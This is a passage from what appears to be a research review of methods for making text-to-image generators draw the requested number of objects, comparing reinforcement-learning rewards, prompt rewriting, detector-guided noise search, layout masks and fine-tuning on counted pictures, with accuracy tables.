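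*Reinforcement Learning Meets Masked Generative Models* (2025) improved counting with CLIP as the reward, even though CLIP counts poorly, which suggests that weak judges can still be useful. GRPO only compares pictures within a group, so the judge has to rank them correctly but doesn't need an exact count. To check this, the researchers scored ten correct pictures against captions with the right number, half that number and twice that number. The argument is sound, but the check doesn't show whether CLIP can tell twenty from nineteen, which is much harder than telling twenty from forty.

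A model could also collect most of the reward by learning to draw a medium-sized crowd. The reward is based on relative error, so for requests of 12 to 30, always drawing 16 objects earns about as much as loosely following the number. Training on each prompt would still favour crowds of the right size for that prompt, but a model that had learned to draw a medium-sized crowd would gain little more by varying its size with the number.

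### Training on two to four objects, testing on more

Liu and colleagues ran two tests of whether Flow-GRPO improves counting beyond the objects and numbers used in training. In the first, they trained the model on 60 types of object and tested it on 20 others, and counting accuracy rose from 53% to 86%. In the second, they trained it to draw two, three or four objects and tested it on five or six, and accuracy rose from 13% to 48%.

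Training therefore multiplied the odds of success by about five on new objects and about six on new numbers. On GenEval's own counting prompts, the factor was 13, based on Zhang and Liu's figures. Much of the improvement, but not all of it, carried over to the new objects and numbers.

Zhao and colleagues tested the trained model on up to ten objects and had people do the counting. They did not test the base model, so the base model's scores in the table come from Yue and Vance.

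| Requested number | Base model, counted by a detector | After Flow-GRPO, counted by people |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 100% |
| 3 | 67% | 98% |
| 4 | 51% | 95% |
| 5 | not reported | 44% |
| 6 | 13% | 30% |
| 7 | 9% | 3% |
| 8 | 9% | 8% |
| 9 | not reported | 3% |
| 10 | 2% | 5% |

The two columns use different objects and judges, and each of the trained model's scores above five is based on 40 pictures, so small differences are not meaningful. But the overall pattern is clear enough. Training helped a lot with counts up to four and noticeably at six, but had no visible effect from seven on.

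The trained model's accuracy fell from 95% at four objects, the largest count in its training, to 44% at five. Some drop is normal because five objects are harder to draw than four, but GPT-4o's image generator fell only from 93% to 71% in the same test and still scored 65% at nine. A model that had learned a general rule for counting should not drop as sharply as the trained model did, so its drop seems to come from going beyond the counts in its training.

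Yue and Vance used their same-noise order to check whether the number of objects at least rises with the number requested. A value of 0.5 means no consistent direction.

| Model | Order, requests of 2–8 | Order, requests of 12–30 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.88 | 0.49 |
| After Flow-GRPO | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| After DiffusionNFT | 0.92 | 0.32 |

Both kinds of training made the models more likely to draw more objects for the larger of two requests when the numbers were small, including six and eight, which Flow-GRPO's training prompts did not contain. Past ten, both trained models more often drew *fewer* objects for the larger request. A detector that undercounts objects in crowded images could exaggerate this reversal, but it would not hide a strong improvement.

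Flow-GRPO thus extended the base model's counting only partly. The base model's count already followed the request up to about ten, though unreliably, and training made it more accurate in the part of that range nearest the rewarded counts. Training did not make the count follow the request for larger numbers, where the base model's count did not follow it either. However, training rewarded only small counts, so the failure past ten does not establish that rewards for larger counts would fail too.

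### Different words for the same number

If a generator can draw twelve watermelons but fails when asked in the usual wording, a better prompt might help it succeed. Guo and colleagues tested four ways of rewriting requests for one to 15 objects on their 15 generators. One changed "twelve watermelons" to "3 times 4 watermelons". The others split the number into a sum, asked for a grid, or described where the objects should go.

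Every way of rewriting the prompts lowered the average success rate. With four tries per prompt, the original wording succeeded 42% of the time, compared with 34% for grids, 26% for products, 23% for sums and 20% for positions. Only three of the 60 combinations of generator and rewriting improved, by one or two percentage points. Adobe's Firefly 3 fell from 42% to 10% when the prompt used products.

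These averages are weaker evidence about large numbers than they seem, because a third of the test requests are for small numbers, which need no help. Seven of the 15 numbers are also either one or prime, so the product method could not break them into smaller numbers (seven objects could only become "1 times 7"). But Yue and Vance tested Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium only on large numbers, and describing the rows and columns of a grid did not help there either.

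The generators in Guo and colleagues' study date from early 2025 or before, and all four rewritings followed fixed templates. A language model that rewrites each prompt freely may do better, as GPT-5.6 Sol did for GPT-Image-2.5 on GenOlympiad's "quantity and precision" tasks. For older generators, the results give no sign that clearer wording would bring out a hidden skill with large numbers.

### Using a detector to change the starting noise

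A detector can also help while the picture is being made. *D2D* (Yoo, Russakovsky and Zhu, 2025) leaves the generator unchanged and searches for a starting noise that leads to the right number of objects.

Because a detector's count has no usable slope, Yoo and colleagues replaced it with a smooth version,

soft count = sum over boxes of S(β × (z − τ)).

Here z is the detector's raw score for a possible object, τ is the cutoff for counting it, and S is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. With β = 300, the rise is so steep that each possible object adds almost exactly 0 or 1 to the count. That makes the count accurate, but the curve is flat nearly everywhere, so it gives the search almost no direction.

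To fix this, they multiplied each term by the box's distance from the cutoff. When the picture has too many objects, the search minimizes

sum over boxes of S(β × (z − τ)) × (z − τ).

This falls steadily as the scores of the counted boxes fall, so the search keeps weakening objects until one drops below the cutoff. When there are too few objects, the signs reverse and the search strengthens faint candidates. A small network makes the changes. The new starting noise is 20% original noise and 80% network output. The process repeats until the soft count matches the request.

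Yoo and colleagues tested this mainly on SDXL-Turbo, a fast version of SDXL that generates an image in one step. They scored the results with a different detector-based counter.

| Prompts | SDXL-Turbo | With the plain soft count | With the full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| One type of object, 1–10 | 20.3% | 20.8% | 43.7% |
| One type of object, 11–20 | 2.6% | 3.4% | 9.9% |
| Two types of object, up to 10 each | 2.1% | 3.1% | 9.8% |

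On two sets of prompts asking for small numbers of objects, the full method corrected about 42% of the pictures that had too few objects and 40% of those that had too many. It also made 27% of the initially correct pictures incorrect.

The generator's parameters never change, so it could already draw each successful picture from some starting noise. These successes aren't evidence that the model can follow the number word, because the search receives the requested number directly and keeps correcting the noise until the detector's count matches it.

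Ordinary sampling might find some of these pictures too. At a success rate of 2.6%, it would need at least five tries per prompt to reach 9.9%, even if a correct picture were always picked when there was one, and more if some prompts are much harder than others. The search takes 11 to 21 seconds per picture, which is a long time for a one-step generator. A fair comparison would spend the same time generating pictures from new seeds, then use the detector to pick the best one.

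### Planning where the objects go

CountGen, the method from *Make It Count* by Binyamin and colleagues, corrects the layout instead. According to Yoo and colleagues, it works inside SDXL while the picture is forming. It finds the separate objects using self-attention, which relates parts of the picture to one another. It then prepares a corrected set of masks, or outlines, and makes the objects fill them using cross-attention, which connects words to parts of the picture.

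In Yoo and colleagues' tests, CountGen raised SDXL's accuracy on requests for one to ten objects from 16% to 30%, in line with its lead on NumBench.

Some generators accept a list of boxes along with the prompt. Yue and Vance gave two of them, GLIGEN and InstanceAssemble, a grid of 12 to 30 boxes, one for each object. People found exactly the right number in 46% of GLIGEN's pictures and 68% of InstanceAssemble's, compared with 59% when Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium started from a noised grid. Some of GLIGEN's boxes contained things that did not look much like the requested object, so an exact count does not guarantee a good picture.

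#### Marking places in the noise

Zhao and colleagues put the layout into the starting noise. A program chooses one box for each requested object and changes the noise inside the boxes. They tried adding a smooth bump to each box, filling every box with the same fixed noise, and shrinking the noise to a tenth of its strength. They fine-tuned FLUX.1-dev with each method on 5,000 line drawings and tested it on rabbits, which were not in the training pictures.

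| Requested number | Ordinary noise | Smooth bumps | Same noise in every box | Weakened noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 78% | 87% | 96% | 88% |
| 10–20 | 19% | 62% | 97% | 95% |
| 20–30 | 3% | 30% | 88% | 96% |
| Above 30 | 4% | 12% | 64% | 75% |
| All, up to 50 | 20% | 39% | 81% | 85% |

The model in the "ordinary noise" column was also fine-tuned on 5,000 counted drawings, so the rise from 20% to 85% comes from the marks, not the drawings. The methods with the sharpest marks gave the most accurate counts but less natural-looking objects. In a separate experiment with requests for up to 100 objects, weakened noise raised accuracy from 9% to 54%, though accuracy reached only 12% for the largest requests.

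The program does the counting here. For a request for twenty rabbits, it marks twenty places, and the generator only has to draw a rabbit in each. The generator could ignore the word "twenty" and still score well. Zhao and colleagues also tried listing every object separately in the prompt, which spells out the number but gives no positions the model can readily use. This method reached only 26%.

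The marks helped less in realistic scenes with two to six objects, where fine-tuning alone gave 75% accuracy and smooth bumps gave 86%. This is consistent with the marks replacing a missing link between number words and large groups of objects, because number words already work fairly well for small counts.

### Learning large numbers from counted pictures

After supervised training on counted pictures, by contrast, the generator has only the prompt and ordinary noise to work from. Zhao and colleagues' fine-tuned models loosely followed large numbers but produced the exact count less than 23% of the time.

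They also tested whether FLUX.1-dev could recognize a number without drawing it. They added noise to a picture of rabbits, had the model predict that noise under captions with every number from one to 50, and took the number that gave the best prediction as the model's answer. The answer was right for 2.5% of pictures before fine-tuning and 3.3% after, compared with 2% for guessing.

An experiment by Zhao and colleagues casts doubt on their conclusion that the limit comes from the architecture of diffusion models. They trained the same generators on pictures in which the objects filled a seven-by-seven grid, starting at the top left.

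| Model | Exact, scattered objects | Exact, grid | Average error, scattered | Average error, grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 18% | 41% | 4.4 | 1.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 19% | 53% | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 20% | 36% | 4.3 | 1.2 |

A model that always drew 25 objects would be off by about 12 on average over this range. An average error of about one means the number of objects depended closely on the number word, even for large numbers. The skill is narrow, since each number corresponds to a single arrangement and the model may have learned where to stop filling the grid. Still, these networks can learn to turn a large number word into roughly the right number of objects.

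### Which remedies rely on the model's own skill

The remedies differ in how they convey the requested number of objects to the generator. The scores below compare each remedy only with its own starting point, because the generators and tests differ from one remedy to another.

| Remedy | What carries the number | Numbers tested | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards for two to four objects | The prompt | 5–6 | 13% | 48% |
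| Rewriting the prompt as a grid | The prompt | 1–15 | 42% | 34% |
| D2D | Corrections from a detector | 11–20 | 2.6% | 9.9% |
| CountGen | A corrected set of masks | 1–10 | 16% | 30% |
| Weakened noise in boxes | One marked place per object | 1–50 | 20% | 85% |

The gain at five and six objects is the best evidence of a skill that the base model already had, since training used neither those numbers nor a layout. D2D is an intermediate case because it relies on pictures the generator can already make but uses a detector to steer generation toward the requested number. CountGen and the marked noise supply the number through a layout. Yue and Vance's grids did too, since the pictures usually kept the grid's number even when the prompt gave a different one.

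Supplying a layout is the sensible choice for someone who needs an image of a cake with twenty candles. But it provides little evidence about whether reinforcement learning can add the missing skill, because the model no longer produces the right number when the layout is removed.

None of these studies tried a direct test, which would combine supervised training with rewards. After fine-tuning on scattered line drawings, FLUX.1-dev drew the exact number in 19% of pictures for requests of 10 to 20 and 3% for 20 to 30. If those rates held for every prompt, about 99% and 52% of groups of 24 pictures would include a correct one. The pictures could also be scored reliably, because the counter that Zhao and colleagues used was right on 99.8% of such drawings. Rewards could then build on a loose link between number words and large groups of objects, as they did for small numbers in Stable Diffusion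 3.5 Medium.
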